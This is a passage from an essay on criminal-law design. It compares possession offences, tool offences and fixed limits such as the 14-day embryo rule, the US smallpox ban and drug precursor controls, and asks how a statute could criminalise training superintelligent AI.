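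### Who has to prove the excuse

Section 57 provides a defence if the person did not have the article for a terrorist purpose, and section 58 provides one if he had a reasonable excuse. In each case, the Act makes it a defence "to prove" the point, which sounds as if the accused must persuade the jury.

Suppose the jurors think there is a 40% chance that a man bought his fertiliser for the garden. If he bears a legal burden, they must convict, because he has not shown that his story is more likely than not to be true. If he bears only an evidential burden, he just has to give some evidence of gardening. The prosecution must then disprove his story beyond reasonable doubt, and a 40% chance that it is true is a reasonable doubt, so the jurors must acquit.

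The House of Lords discussed this distinction in *R v DPP, ex parte Kebilene* (1999), a challenge to the predecessor of section 57 based on the presumption of innocence. Section 118 of the 2000 Act then settled the question for both offences. Once the accused produces enough evidence to raise the defence, the jury must accept it unless the prosecution disproves it beyond reasonable doubt.

In *R v G and R v J*, the judges used the example of the gardener. The prosecution could rebut his excuse by showing that he had neglected his garden, owned no tools or had bought far more fertiliser than he could use. On Lee's account, the prosecution only has to disprove the excuse, not prove a terrorist purpose. That makes sense for section 58, where the defence is any reasonable excuse. It fits section 57 less well, because the defence there is the absence of a terrorist purpose, and disproving that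 seems to mean proving the purpose. In practice, a jury that has found the circumstances suspicious and rejected the gardening story will probably infer a terrorist purpose.

A possession offence therefore postpones the argument about purpose until the prosecution has proved that the accused had the thing. This helps the prosecution greatly against a suspect with a shed full of chemicals, who may have no plausible explanation. An AI company accused of holding chips for a forbidden project would produce customers, contracts and a business plan. If it bore only an evidential burden, the prosecutor would then have to prove intent (difficulty 2), having gained almost nothing from the offence.

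### Curiosity as an excuse

*R v Copeland* (2020) concerned a much older possession offence, section 4 of the Explosive Substances Act 1883. It applies to anyone who makes or knowingly has an explosive in circumstances that raise a reasonable suspicion that he doesn't have it for a lawful object. He is guilty unless he can show that his object was lawful. Copeland, a young man with an autism spectrum disorder, had bought chemicals and made small quantities of a sensitive explosive called HMTD. He said he was experimenting for his own education. The trial judge ruled in advance that this could not be a lawful object, and the Court of Appeal agreed.

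The Supreme Court reversed the ruling by three votes to two. The majority held that private experimentation and self-education can be lawful objects, even if the accused does not connect them to a further useful goal. They accepted that the object may not be lawful where the experimenter knows that he will endanger other people or their property. The decision entitled Copeland to put his explanation to a jury, which could still disbelieve it.

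The defendant known as G was a prisoner with paranoid schizophrenia who had collected information about explosives, he said, to wind up the prison staff. The House of Lords held that this could not be a reasonable excuse under section 58, whatever part his illness had played. His purpose was not a terrorist one, but section 58 does not require one. A defendant can have a lawful object without having a reasonable excuse, so a drafter's choice between the two phrases may decide the case.

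Experimentation is the ordinary work of AI laboratories. If a statute banned possessing certain models or equipment except for a "lawful object", a company that was trying to build superintelligence would have no defence, because the ban itself would make that object unlawful. But a company that wanted to find out what a run ten times larger than its last would produce could rely on *Copeland*, and its claim of curiosity might well be honest. The majority's reservation about danger to others would help a prosecutor only if the company knew of the danger, and researchers disagree about how great it is.

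### Tools that honest people also use

Far more people have an innocent reason to own a password cracker than to own the explosive HMTD. Security consultants use much the same programs as criminals, because they are paid to break into their clients' systems before criminals do. Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, which Parliament added in 2006, therefore makes guilt depend on what a person intends or believes. Anyone who makes, adapts or supplies an article, including a program, commits an offence if they intend someone to use it for hacking or a related offence. A supplier is also guilty if they believe the article is "likely to be used" in that way. Obtaining a tool is an offence only if the person means to use it for such a crime or to pass it on for that purpose. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

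A researcher who writes an attack program and keeps it on her own machine is therefore safe unless she intends a crime, even if she knows that criminals would want it. If she publishes it, she is at risk once she believes that it is likely to be misused. The Act does not define "likely". Crown Prosecution Service guidance suggests that prosecutors consider whether the developer made the article mainly for crime, whether it is sold through legitimate channels, and whether many people use it lawfully. These questions are sensible, but prosecutors must still use their own judgment to decide where the line falls.

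The Fraud Act 2006 is stricter about possession. Section 6 makes it an offence to have any article "for use in the course of or in connection with any fraud", such as a blank bank card or a template for a utility bill, with a maximum sentence of five years. Parliament borrowed the idea from the older offence of going equipped for theft. In *R v Ellames* (1974), the Court of Appeal had held that a person accused of that offence must intend some future use of the article, but need not have a particular theft in mind. Past use is not enough. "For use in" therefore describes the holder's intention, and section 6 is a preparation offence that requires both intent and possession of an article.

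Section 7 punishes people who make or supply articles for use in fraud, with a maximum of ten years in prison. The prosecutor can prove either that they intended the article for fraud or that they knew it was "designed or adapted" for it. The second route does not require proof of intent. It works well for a device that fits over a cash machine and copies cards, because nobody designs one for any other reason.

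These tests give different results when applied to AI. Under "for use in", the prosecutor must show that the developer intended superintelligence. Under "designed or adapted", she must point to a feature of the system that reveals its function. Under "likely to be used", she must show that the developer thought superintelligence was likely. That test would not cover a developer who put the chance at one in ten, though for a harm as grave as campaigners fear, those odds might seem high enough to justify a ban.

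### The 2026 offences aimed at AI tools

Parliament has already written tool offences for AI. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* inserts section 46A into the Sexual Offences Act 2003. The new section makes it an offence to "make or adapt a thing for use for creating, or facilitating the creation of" child sexual abuse images, or to possess, supply or offer to supply a thing "made or adapted" for that use. A "thing" includes a program, information in electronic form and a service. The maximum sentence is five years.

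The government's factsheet on this part of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) describes the practice ministers wanted to stop. Offenders take an ordinary image model, train it further on abuse images or on pictures of one child so that it produces abuse material more readily, and sell the result. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes abuse images, found a web page linking to models for generating images of 128 named victims. Making, possessing or distributing the images was already a crime, but possessing the model was not.

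Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* bans making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply "nudification" tools, which make fake intimate images of real people. The test is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the tool was made or supplied "for use as a generator" of these images, so the private intentions of the maker or supplier are not decisive. The maximum sentence is three years. There is no possession offence. The Lords had proposed one, but the minister Sarah Jones told MPs in April 2026 that the government saw no need for it (debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026). She argued that the supply offence and new duties on chatbot providers would together amount to an effective ban.

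Both offences have defences for people preventing or investigating crime, for the intelligence agencies, and for the communications regulator Ofcom and those who assist it. None of these directly covers a company testing whether its own model can produce illegal images. Hanson (2025) explained in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that existing law blocked companies from running such tests or exposed them to significant legal risk, so they could not tell when their safeguards had failed. Hanson, the Home Office minister, proposed a power to make regulations giving a defence to testers authorised by the Secretary of State. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet calls this a "delegated power", so a company needs both regulations and an authorisation before it can rely on the defence. A ban on training dangerous models would have the same problem, since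 somebody has to handle such models to learn what makes them dangerous.

Section 99 came into force on 29 June 2026. Under section 255 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, section 72 starts only when ministers make regulations, and the official copy of Part 5 of the Act still marked it as prospective in late August. There is no case law on section 72, and it is too early to expect much on section 99.

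Neither offence has an equivalent of section 118. A person found with an abuse-image model must "prove" that he neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was, or that somebody sent it to him unasked and he did not keep it for an unreasonable time. Someone who has made a nudification tool must prove that he "took all reasonable steps" to stop people using it on others without their consent. On an ordinary reading, these defences impose legal burdens. But in 2004 the House of Lords used the Human Rights Act to hold that a similarly worded defence to a charge of belonging to a banned organisation imposed only an evidential burden, and a court might do the same here.

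| Offence | Link to the final crime | Excuse, and who must prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Section 57, Terrorism Act 2000 | Circumstances that suggest a terrorist purpose | No such purpose; the prosecution must disprove it once the accused raises it |
| Section 58, Terrorism Act 2000 | Information useful to terrorists by its nature | Reasonable excuse; the prosecution must disprove it once the accused raises it |
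| Section 4, Explosive Substances Act 1883 | Circumstances that suggest no lawful object | Lawful object; the accused must show it |
| Section 3A, Computer Misuse Act 1990 | Intention, or a supplier's belief that misuse is likely | No special defence |
| Section 6, Fraud Act 2006 | Intention that someone will use the article in a fraud | No special defence |
| Section 72, Crime and Policing Act 2026 | Thing made or adapted for creating abuse images | Several, including ignorance for possessors and suppliers; the accused must prove it, unless a court reads the words down |
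| Section 99, Crime and Policing Act 2026 | Thing that a reasonable person would consider meant for making fake intimate images | All reasonable steps; the accused must prove it, unless a court reads the words down |

Putting the burden of proof on a large company is easier to justify than putting it on a teenager with suspicious downloads. The company has the test results, the safety reviews and the staff who made the decisions, and the prosecutor has none of them. A company that knows it will have to prove it took reasonable steps also has a reason to record them. Records would be weakest at small firms, which might have been just as careful.

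### The chatbot offence that Parliament rejected

In March 2026 the House of Lords voted for much broader amendments. *Creation of criminal offense for unsafe AI chatbots gets UK lawmakers' backing* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that they would have required companies to assess and reduce the risks of their chatbots, with up to five years' imprisonment for breaches. One clause, printed in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), would have made it an offence to create or supply a chatbot "which produces content" that promotes terrorist offences, threatens national security or encourages activity that endangers the public. Another would have made it an offence to supply a chatbot that had not been assessed for the risk of producing such content. *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026), a note by the law firm RPC, describes a wider list of content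 for users under 18, which included material encouraging suicide, eating disorders and bullying.

That clause omits the words "for use", so a developer would have been liable for what its chatbot produced even if it had built the chatbot to help people with their tax returns. The clause would have avoided disputes about what a general-purpose system is for, but it would have criminalised output that no developer can completely rule out.

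The Commons rejected the amendments on 14 April. The government instead offered a report by the end of the year and a power to extend the Online Safety Act to more chatbots. Baroness Kidron, who led the campaign, told the Lords that this was "process not action" and asked them to insist on the amendments, according to Parallel Parliament. The Lords declined by 121 votes to 115 on 16 April, as UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026) records, and the bill became law on 29 April without the offence. Wiggin's *Intimate Image Abuse and AI Chatbots* wrongly lists the offence among the Act's contents, and RPC was still treating the amendments as pending in June.

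### A general-purpose model

The factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* says that section 72 "will not criminalise AI developers" and is aimed at offenders who optimise models to create abuse images. But the Act contains no exemption for developers, who must rely on the words "for use", and it isn't certain how a court will interpret that phrase.

Suppose a company releases an image model that can draw almost anything, including, for someone who knows how to get past its filters, a child being abused. Whether the company has made the model *for* that use depends on whether "for" refers to purpose or just to capability. In *Ellames* and *Zafar*, the courts took similar words to refer to what the accused intended, so a court would probably acquit the company. Under the possession limb, by contrast, someone who downloads a model that an offender has retrained on abuse images has a thing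 "made or adapted" for that use, whatever he wants it for, and must rely on the defence that he had no cause to suspect.

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, saw the same gap. Parallel Parliament reports that he supported an amendment because the bill left out general-purpose models that users could manipulate into producing the same images. The amendment would have required risk assessments for image generation, but the Lords defeated it by 145 votes to 121, according to UK Parliament. In November 2025 Kidron had proposed a similar duty for services outside the clause, with penalties of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever was greater. Both proposals were breach-of-duty offences or something close to them. Their supporters had evidently concluded that a tool offence could not reach a company that never meant to make such a tool.

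Section 99 comes nearer to covering general-purpose developers, because it replaces the maker's intention with the view of a reasonable person. A founder who is open about their aims and one who keeps quiet would be in much the same position if their products, advertising and safeguards looked alike. A jury can apply this test to a nudification app, since the name and advertisements usually make its function obvious. Applying it to superintelligence would be much harder, because jurors have no everyday experience of what a training run is for and each side's experts would disagree.

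If a drafter replaced "CSA images" in section 46A with "superintelligence", it would be an offence to make a thing for use for "facilitating the creation of" superintelligence. That could cover a coding assistant that helps engineers write training software, or a program that designs better chips. If "for use" refers to purpose, the offence would cover almost none of these tools, but if it refers to capability, it would cover almost every modern software company. The existing offence avoids this problem because an offender who retrains a model to make abuse images needs a particular kind of data, which is evidence of his purpose. The data for a very large general training run is much the same whether the company hopes to build superintelligence or a better search engine.

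### Possession and the training run

A training run is an event, so a company can possess only its inputs, which are chips, data and software, and its output, a file containing the model's internal numerical values. Engineers normally save copies of that file, called checkpoints, at intervals during the run so that a hardware fault does not destroy weeks of work. A checkpoint is "information in electronic form", so wording like that of the 2026 Act could cover making, adapting, possessing or supplying one.

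An offence of possessing a forbidden model would help prosecutors, who would not need to prove who had trained it, when, or in which country. The offence would last for as long as the company kept the file, and deleting it would not excuse the earlier possession. It would also cover a company that bought or stole a model instead of training one. Section 72 adds useful provisions, including liability for directors who consent or connive and for British companies acting abroad. Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026) notes that section 250 of the Act now makes a company liable for any offence that a senior manager commits while acting within their actual or apparent authority.

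The same features also cause the disadvantages. Once somebody publishes a model, thousands of people may have copies, and a possession offence would apply to all of them. The 2026 Act partly protects websites that store files for their users, if they promptly remove a prohibited generator once they know about it, but a student who has downloaded a forbidden model gets no such protection. The offence would also start late. The prosecutor wanted to intervene when the company had installed its chips but had no job running, and at that point the company has no model to possess. She would have to charge it with possessing the chips in suspicious circumstances, on the pattern of section 57, and chips in a data centre are not suspicious.

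A prohibited AI model would also be harder to recognise than a prohibited document. Under section 58, a judge can read a bomb manual and see what it is useful for. To find out what a checkpoint can do, someone has to run and test it, and the results depend on how good the tests are. The size of the file also does not show how much compute was used to train the model.

The same Act also bans SIM farms, devices that criminals use to send scam texts in bulk, according to the government's summary of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. The bill defined a SIM farm by its capacity to use five or more SIM cards, which a police officer can check by counting the slots. But AI regulators usually use training compute, which can't be reliably determined from the finished model. An offence based on training compute would therefore have to punish carrying out the training run rather than possessing the resulting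 model.

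## What happens when a statute forbids a scientific step at a fixed line?

Since 1990, it has been a crime in Britain to keep a human embryo growing in the laboratory for more than 14 days. The prosecutor does not have to prove the scientist's purpose, which might have been to find a treatment for miscarriage. The limit is old enough to show where a fixed line works and where scientists can get around it without meaning to.

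### The 14-day limit

Section 3 of the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* bans creating, keeping or using a human embryo outside the body without a licence, with narrow exceptions. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) issues the licences, but it cannot license some activities, including keeping or using an embryo "after the appearance of the primitive streak", a faint band of cells that marks the future head-to-tail axis of the body.

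Two biologists might disagree about whether a faint streak has appeared, so section 3(4) adds a count of days. The law treats the streak as having appeared by the end of day 14 at the latest. Day 1 is the day the laboratory started to create the embryo, and time in storage does not count. If a laboratory fertilises an egg on 1 March and never freezes the embryo, the experiment must stop by the end of 14 March, even if no streak has appeared. If the streak appears on 13 March, the experiment must stop then. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body, describes the count as a gloss that gives an ambiguous biological term a more precise legal meaning.

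Doing something that no licence can authorise carries up to ten years in prison, while doing work that the HFEA could have licensed but didn't carries up to two. Licence holders have a defence if they prove that they took all reasonable steps and exercised all due diligence, which might help a scientist whose colleague forgot to remove an embryo from an incubator before the legal limit.

Scientists must also justify research that stays within the 14-day limit. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Fifth Report* describes how each research application goes to the HFEA's licence committee. The licence committee can approve research only for purposes listed in the Act, and only if the research needs embryos. The Act therefore combines a justification test, which a regulator applies before the work starts, with a fixed limit that no justification can override.

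The 14-day limit on embryo research came from a committee of inquiry that the philosopher Mary Warnock chaired from 1982 to 1984. Franklin (2019), in *Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report*, traces it to a meeting on 9 November 1983, when the sixteen members chose the primitive streak as its biological basis. Warnock also wanted a number. According to *The Warnock Report and the 14-day rule*, an article from the fertility and genetics charity Progress Educational Trust, she knew that a successful law relies on certainty, and people can apply and monitor a count of days more consistently than a stage of development. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026) quotes her as saying that "everyone can count up to 14".

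Mary Warnock denied having picked the 14-day limit at random, but other limits were possible. The Spectator (1984) noted newspaper reports that the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists had put it at 18 days. Her committee had expected such disagreement. It wrote, in a passage that a minister read to the Commons (Hansard, 1984), that people generally agreed on the need for barriers but would never all agree on where to place them. The appearance of the primitive streak is a reason to stop at about two weeks rather than ten weeks, but the exact day is a convention, useful because everyone follows the same one.

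### How the line has held

For about 25 years, the 14-day limit on growing human embryos did not restrict scientists' work, because embryos survived in the laboratory for five or six days at most. Progress Educational Trust's *Should we extend the 14-day period for cultivating human embryos* described the rule as having been "distinctly theoretical" until 2016, when researchers kept embryos alive for 13 days. According to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, laboratories now destroy embryos that reach the limit because the law requires it.

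Only the last decade provides evidence of whether people obey the rule when doing so means giving something up. They appear to have obeyed it, and there seems to have been no prosecution. But they are a small group of licensed scientists who need to publish their results and renew their licences, and the record would not include anyone working in secret.

Other countries have copied the 14-day limit. In Australia, New South Wales's *Human Cloning for Reproduction and Other Prohibited Practices Act 2003* made it a separate offence to develop an embryo outside a woman's body for more than 14 days. The United States never passed explicit regulations, but its scientists observe the limit as part of an international consensus, according to *The Warnock Report and International Human Embryo Research Policies*, a Baker Institute paper. A consensus is easier to loosen than a statute. In 2021 the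 International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines had supported the limit, removed longer experiments from its list of prohibited work.

The Netherlands recently relaxed its law on embryo research but kept its time limit. On 10 November 2026 the Dutch Senate voted 38 to 35 to let scientists create embryos for research, where previously they could only use embryos left over from fertility treatment. Infobae's *Países Bajos aprobó una ley que permite crear embriones humanos* (2026) reports that scientists may still keep them for no more than 14 days and may not implant them.

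Britain's regulator, the HFEA, has recommended that the government extend the 14-day limit, because researchers can increasingly sustain embryos for longer and could learn from doing so. BioEdge reports that a bioethicist writing in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* has called for a 28-day limit. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics has been reviewing the rule since early 2025 and planned to report in autumn 2026. It convened more than 100 members of the public (*Citizens' Summit to explore public views on future of the '14-day rule'*, 2026) and aims to set out options for ministers without arguing for one. Any extension would need an Act of Parliament.

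Most of the pressure to move the limit came after it began to restrict research. A government that set a limit on training compute far above current practice could likewise expect easy agreement at first, then lobbying as the largest training runs approached the limit.

The limit also doesn't apply to some older embryos. *Could research on 16-19 day human embryo provide insight*, an article by the law firm Bristows, explains that scientists lawfully studied an embryo that had developed for 16 to 19 days. It came from a woman's body and fell under the Human Tissue Act 2004, whereas the 1990 Act covers only live embryos outside the body. The scientists did not evade the limit, because Parliament meant it to restrict growing embryos in a laboratory, which they had not done.

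### How cloning escaped the definition

A day limit has no effect on something the law does not cover. The 1990 Act originally defined an embryo as "a live human embryo where fertilisation is complete". In 1996 scientists in Scotland produced Dolly the sheep by cell nuclear replacement, which replaces an egg's nucleus with one from an adult's body cell. The technique uses no sperm, so fertilisation never takes place.

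Bruno Quintavalle, a campaigner for the Pro-Life Alliance, argued in the High Court that the Act therefore did not cover human embryos made this way. Ministers had relied on advice that judges would follow the Act's purpose rather than its literal words, as one minister told the Lords (Hansard, 2001). On 15 November 2001 Mr Justice Crane took the words literally and ruled for Quintavalle. Making these embryos now required no licence, so the HFEA could no longer prevent the birth of a cloned baby by refusing one.

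Ministers introduced the bill that became the *Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001* on 21 November. The Lords and the Commons each took a single day over its main stages, and it became law on 4 December. The Act contained one offence, placing in a woman "a human embryo which has been created otherwise than by fertilisation". The maximum sentence was ten years, and in England and Wales a prosecution needed the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions.

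Parliament feared the birth of a cloned child, but the offence did not require any intent to produce one. A doctor who placed the embryo was guilty even if the pregnancy would certainly have failed. Nobody places an embryo by accident, and a cloned child could not be born without that step. Banning only that step left scientists free to study cloned embryos in the laboratory, which the government wanted to allow under licence.

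The bill did not ban the steps before placing the embryo either. A member of the Lords objected that attempting to place a cloned embryo would be a crime but creating one would not (Hansard, 2001). A clinic that had created the embryo and booked the patient would have been roughly as close to the offence as Tony Campbell was when police arrested him outside the post office. Ministers accepted the gap and appealed against the High Court ruling.

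Haste also left the meaning of "embryo" unclear. According to Hansard's *Human Reproductive Cloning Bill*, the health minister Hazel Blears told the Commons that the word had the same meaning in the bill as in the 1990 Act. But the High Court had just held that something created without fertilisation was not an embryo under that Act. On that meaning, the new offence would have applied to nothing, because it covered only embryos created without fertilisation. No judge would have read it that way, given the offence's wording, but the minister's answer was an awkward one to have on record about a crime that carries up to ten years in prison.

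The government won its appeal in January 2002, and the House of Lords upheld that decision in March 2003. Lord Bingham held that the court's task was to give effect to Parliament's purpose (e-lawresources, *R v S of S for Health ex parte Quintavalle*) and that cloned embryos came within the Act. Lord Steyn said that courts should generally treat statutes as "always speaking", so that they apply to present-day conditions (*Regina v Secretary of State for Health ex parte Quintavalle*, case summary).

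Progress Educational Trust's *Shoddy judgement from law lords* disputes the premise of Bingham's ruling, that Parliament in 1990 did not know an embryo could exist without fertilisation. The Warnock Report of 1984 mentions cell nuclear replacement, so Parliament could have covered it but chose words that did not. If that is right, the judges drew a new line rather than updating an old one. Quintavalle's case concerned a regulator's powers, not a prosecution, but the same definition determines who can go to prison, so a scientist who had relied on the plain wording would have had reason to complain.

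### What replaced the cloning ban

The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008 dealt with the problem by changing the definition of an embryo. The new definition does not mention completed fertilisation, and it includes an egg undergoing "any other process capable of resulting in an embryo". Ministers can also extend the definition by regulations as science develops, without a new Act. Parliament changed the start of the 14-day count too, because it had run from the day when "the gametes are mixed", and cloning does not involve mixing gametes.

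The *Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001* banned placing one kind of embryo in a woman. Parliament repealed it, and since the repeal took effect on 1 October 2009, the law has banned placing any embryo in a woman except a "permitted" one. A permitted embryo comes from an egg from a woman's ovaries and sperm from a man's testes, and nobody has altered its DNA or added cells to it. The maximum sentence is still ten years.

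A law that lists what is allowed also bans techniques its drafters never considered. Scientists are trying to make human eggs and sperm from stem cells, and some think they could succeed within about seven years, according to the Nuffield Council. Such an egg would not have come from an ovary, so a clinic that used it to start a pregnancy would commit an offence. But this approach also makes good new techniques illegal until the law changes. The Act includes a power to make exceptions for treatments that prevent serious mitochondrial disease, and Parliament used it in 2015. Other useful alterations would need new legislation.

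### Embryo models made from stem cells

The newest challenge to the 14-day limit comes from stem cell-based embryo models. Scientists can grow human stem cells into clusters that organise themselves much as an early embryo does, without using an egg or sperm at any stage. These models could help explain miscarriage and infertility, and show whether medicines are safe in pregnancy. In the Nuffield Council's view, they currently fall outside regulation in the UK, so a laboratory can grow one for longer than 14 days without a licence.

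The day count in section 3(4) also fits embryo models poorly. In 2023 a team at the Weizmann Institute in Israel grew models outside the womb for eight days and reported that they had reached a stage equivalent to day 14 of a natural embryo. The count would allow such a model nearly another week. If Parliament applied the section to models, the primitive streak would still be a limit, but enforcing it would depend on identifying the streak, and the count was meant to avoid disputes about that. Some models also lack tissues that an embryo has, and might never form a normal streak.

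It is not certain that embryo models fall wholly outside the Act, which now defines an embryo simply as "a live human embryo" without saying what makes something one. After *Quintavalle*, a court might hold that a model complete enough to develop like an embryo comes within Parliament's purpose. A scientist who had grown it for 15 days would then have committed an offence punishable by up to ten years in prison, without knowing where the line was. The Nuffield Council warns of disproportionate legal action that would effectively stop the research, as it says a similar legal interpretation has already done in Australia.

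Britain has so far relied on a voluntary code of practice for embryo models, published in 2024 by the university research network Cambridge Reproduction and the Progress Educational Trust. The Nuffield Council supports the code but doubts it will be enough if models come to have troubling features, such as a capacity to feel pain. It wants Parliament to state that models and embryos are legally distinct, to ban implanting a model in a human or an animal for reproduction, and to create a "regulatory sandbox" in which regulators can test lighter forms of oversight.

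Ministers could act more quickly, but more crudely, by using their power to extend the definition of an embryo. Every rule about embryos would then apply to models, including the 14-day limit and the ten-year penalty. The Nuffield Council rejects treating models as embryos because models raise different ethical questions. Its proposed ban on implanting models resembles the 2001 Act, since it prohibits one physical act that is easy to recognise and that no legitimate researcher needs to perform. The ban would probably last longer than a limit on how long or how far a model may develop, because it does not depend on how the model is made.

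### Smallpox and the "peaceful purpose" test

The chapter of the US criminal code on biological weapons contains both a fixed line and a justification test. The justification test is in 18 USC 175(b), which Congress added in 2001. It makes it an offence to knowingly possess a biological agent, toxin or delivery system "of a type or in a quantity" that, under the circumstances, is not reasonably justified by a protective, research or other peaceful purpose. The maximum sentence is ten years. The prosecutor does not have to prove that the person meant to use it as a weapon. Possession for use as a weapon is a separate offence under section 175(a), with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment.

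The test is whether the reason someone gives for having a material fits what they have. A hospital laboratory can hold a few vials of a dangerous bacterium to check its diagnostic tests. If it grew fifty litres, that reason would no longer explain the amount. The same vials might need more explaining in a garage. The statute sets no quantities, so a jury has to decide what counts as reasonable, probably after hearing from scientists on both sides.

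Congress treated smallpox differently in 2004. Section 175c forbids anyone to knowingly produce, synthesise, acquire or possess the variola virus, which causes smallpox, without the authority of the Secretary of Health and Human Services. The minimum sentence is 25 years, for an unauthorised vaccine researcher as well as a terrorist. Such a harsh rule is tolerable mainly because smallpox no longer exists in nature and only two laboratories officially keep the virus, so nobody comes across it in ordinary work. Britain's ban on possessing nuclear weapons without authority also relies on people not coming across them in the course of their work.

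In 2014, staff clearing a storeroom on the National Institutes of Health campus in Maryland found forgotten vials of smallpox dating from the 1950s. The statute's word "knowingly" protected everyone who had worked near that storeroom for decades, but it would have given little protection to anyone who found the vials and decided to keep them.

The numerical limit in Section 175c has worked much less well than Warnock's. The section defines variola to include any "derivative" of the virus that has more than 85% of its gene sequence. Virologists pointed out that close relatives, including the harmless virus used in smallpox vaccine, might exceed 85% by some ways of measuring. A percentage of a gene sequence is harder to apply than a count of days because people must first agree how to compare the sequences. A federal advisory board on biosecurity recommended repealing the section in 2006, and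 the Justice Department's lawyers advised in 2008 that it did not cover other naturally occurring poxviruses.

A scientist can also learn how to make the smallpox virus, variola, without working on it. In 2017 a Canadian team announced that it had built horsepox, a related virus, from pieces of DNA ordered by post. The work was lawful because horsepox is not variola, but critics argued that the method would help someone make smallpox. An offence of possessing the finished smallpox virus does not stop scientists from learning such methods.

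### Clarity, evasion and fairness

| | 14-day limit | Smallpox ban, section 175c | Peaceful-purpose test, section 175(b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | A count of days, once it is clear that the thing is an embryo | Clear for the natural virus, disputed for relatives | Depends on type, quantity and circumstances |
| Main route round it | A different technique, such as a stem cell model | Work on a related virus | A plausible research purpose |
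| Who may be treated unfairly | The researcher with a good reason to continue to day 15 | The unauthorised researcher who means no harm | The honest person whose reason looks odd |

Under the 14-day limit, a scientist can check the calendar to know whether tomorrow's experiment would be a crime. Under section 175(b), a careful scientist can be confident about ordinary quantities but has to guess about unusual ones. The case of Steve Kurtz, an art professor in Buffalo who used harmless bacteria in his exhibitions, shows the risk. In 2004, police responding to his wife's death noticed his laboratory equipment, and federal agents investigated him under section 175. A grand jury instead indicted him for mail and wire fraud over how he had obtained the bacteria, and a judge dismissed that case in 2008. An exhibition is surely a peaceful purpose, but Kurtz could not point to a rule that settled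 the question on the first day of the investigation.

A precisely worded ban can fail because a cross-reference is out of date. Congress had also made it an offence, in section 175b (separate from section 175), to possess listed agents without registering. In 2018 a federal judge in Georgia dismissed a charge against a man accused of possessing ricin, because officials had renumbered the regulations and the statute still cited the old number. Congress corrected the reference the next year. A "reasonably justified" test would not have failed this way, because it doesn't depend on a list.

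How easily people can evade a fixed line depends largely on what it measures. A time limit is hard to evade. Two laboratories cannot each grow the same embryo for ten days and both claim to be within the limit, because the count follows the embryo and freezing only pauses it. A quantity limit is easier to evade, since someone can divide a stock among several people or places. A test of justification handles division and new techniques better, because a jury can consider the whole arrangement. However, allowing "bona fide research" makes it easy to offer a cover story, and a well-funded institution can produce better paperwork to support one than an amateur can.

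If an AI statute borrowed the American "reasonably justified" test, a company planning a training run of unprecedented size would almost automatically pass, unless the statute also listed which purposes count. The company would have a peaceful purpose and a quantity of chips to match it. Hobbyists and small firms with badly written plans would fail more often, but they are unlikely to have enough chips for such a run.

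Fixed lines are unfair in a more predictable way. An embryologist who stops on day 14 may miss a discovery about miscarriage, while one who runs a pointless experiment on day 13 breaks no law if the HFEA licensed it. People can accept this when the loss is small or they share the moral reason for the line, but accepting it gets harder as the benefit of crossing the line grows. Moving the line then looks like giving in to those who would gain, even when the reasons are good. The HFEA would be in a stronger position if the 1990 Act had set a date for reviewing the 14-day limit, before anyone could keep an embryo alive long enough to need more days.

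## Do offences aimed at inputs reduce the final harm?

Drug law offers better evidence than laws on cloning, smallpox or terrorism, because nobody can count the cloned babies, outbreaks or attacks that those laws have prevented. People buy and use illegal drugs every day, and public agencies record prices, purity and the number of users who end up in hospital. When a government restricts an ingredient on a known date, researchers can check whether those figures change.

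In drug control, a precursor is a chemical that becomes part of the drug itself. Ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, which are also cold remedies, are precursors of methamphetamine. Producers use other chemicals only to process the drug, such as the potassium permanganate used in refining cocaine. American law regulates both kinds as "listed chemicals".

### How American law controls listed chemicals

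The Chemical Diversion and Trafficking Act, which took effect in 1989, requires wholesalers to record sales of listed chemicals above a threshold amount, and investigators can inspect the records. Firms must also report suspicious orders, such as those for extraordinary quantities. Under section 842 of title 21 of the U.S. Code, even a negligent failure to keep a record or make a report is unlawful, although negligence alone brings a civil penalty and not prison.

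The serious offences are in section 841(c). It is a crime to possess a listed chemical intending to make an illegal drug, or to possess or distribute one knowing, or having reasonable cause to believe, that someone will use it to make an illegal drug. The maximum sentence is 20 years for the more tightly controlled chemicals. Another offence covers people who split a large transaction into small ones to avoid the record-keeping rules. A statute that limited training compute would need a similar offence to stop developers dividing one run into several.

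The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *12.15 Controlled Substance—Possession or Distribution of Listed Chemical* defines "reasonable cause to believe" as knowing facts that would lead a reasonable person in the same position to conclude that someone would use the chemical to make drugs. Jurors must consider the defendant's knowledge and sophistication, so a new shop assistant may be innocent where an experienced wholesaler would be guilty. The defendant need not have known that the chemical was on a list.

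This removes difficulty 1, because nobody has to have started making the drug, and it eases difficulty 2, because a seller who is indifferent to what customers do can still be guilty. The U.S. Code's *Prohibited acts C* also makes it an offence to possess equipment, such as a three-neck round-bottom flask, with the same knowledge, intent or reasonable cause to believe that it will be used to make a controlled substance.

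### The closure of two suppliers in 1995

Another law in 1995 extended the controls to products in which ephedrine was the only active ingredient and let the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) revoke a distributor's registration without proving criminal intent. That May, the DEA shut down two suppliers that appear to have provided more than half of the precursors used to make methamphetamine in the United States. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, used the shutdowns as a natural experiment, comparing prices, hospital records and arrests before and after.

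| Measure | Change after the closure | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Tripled | Within 4 months |
| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% | Nearly complete within 18 months |
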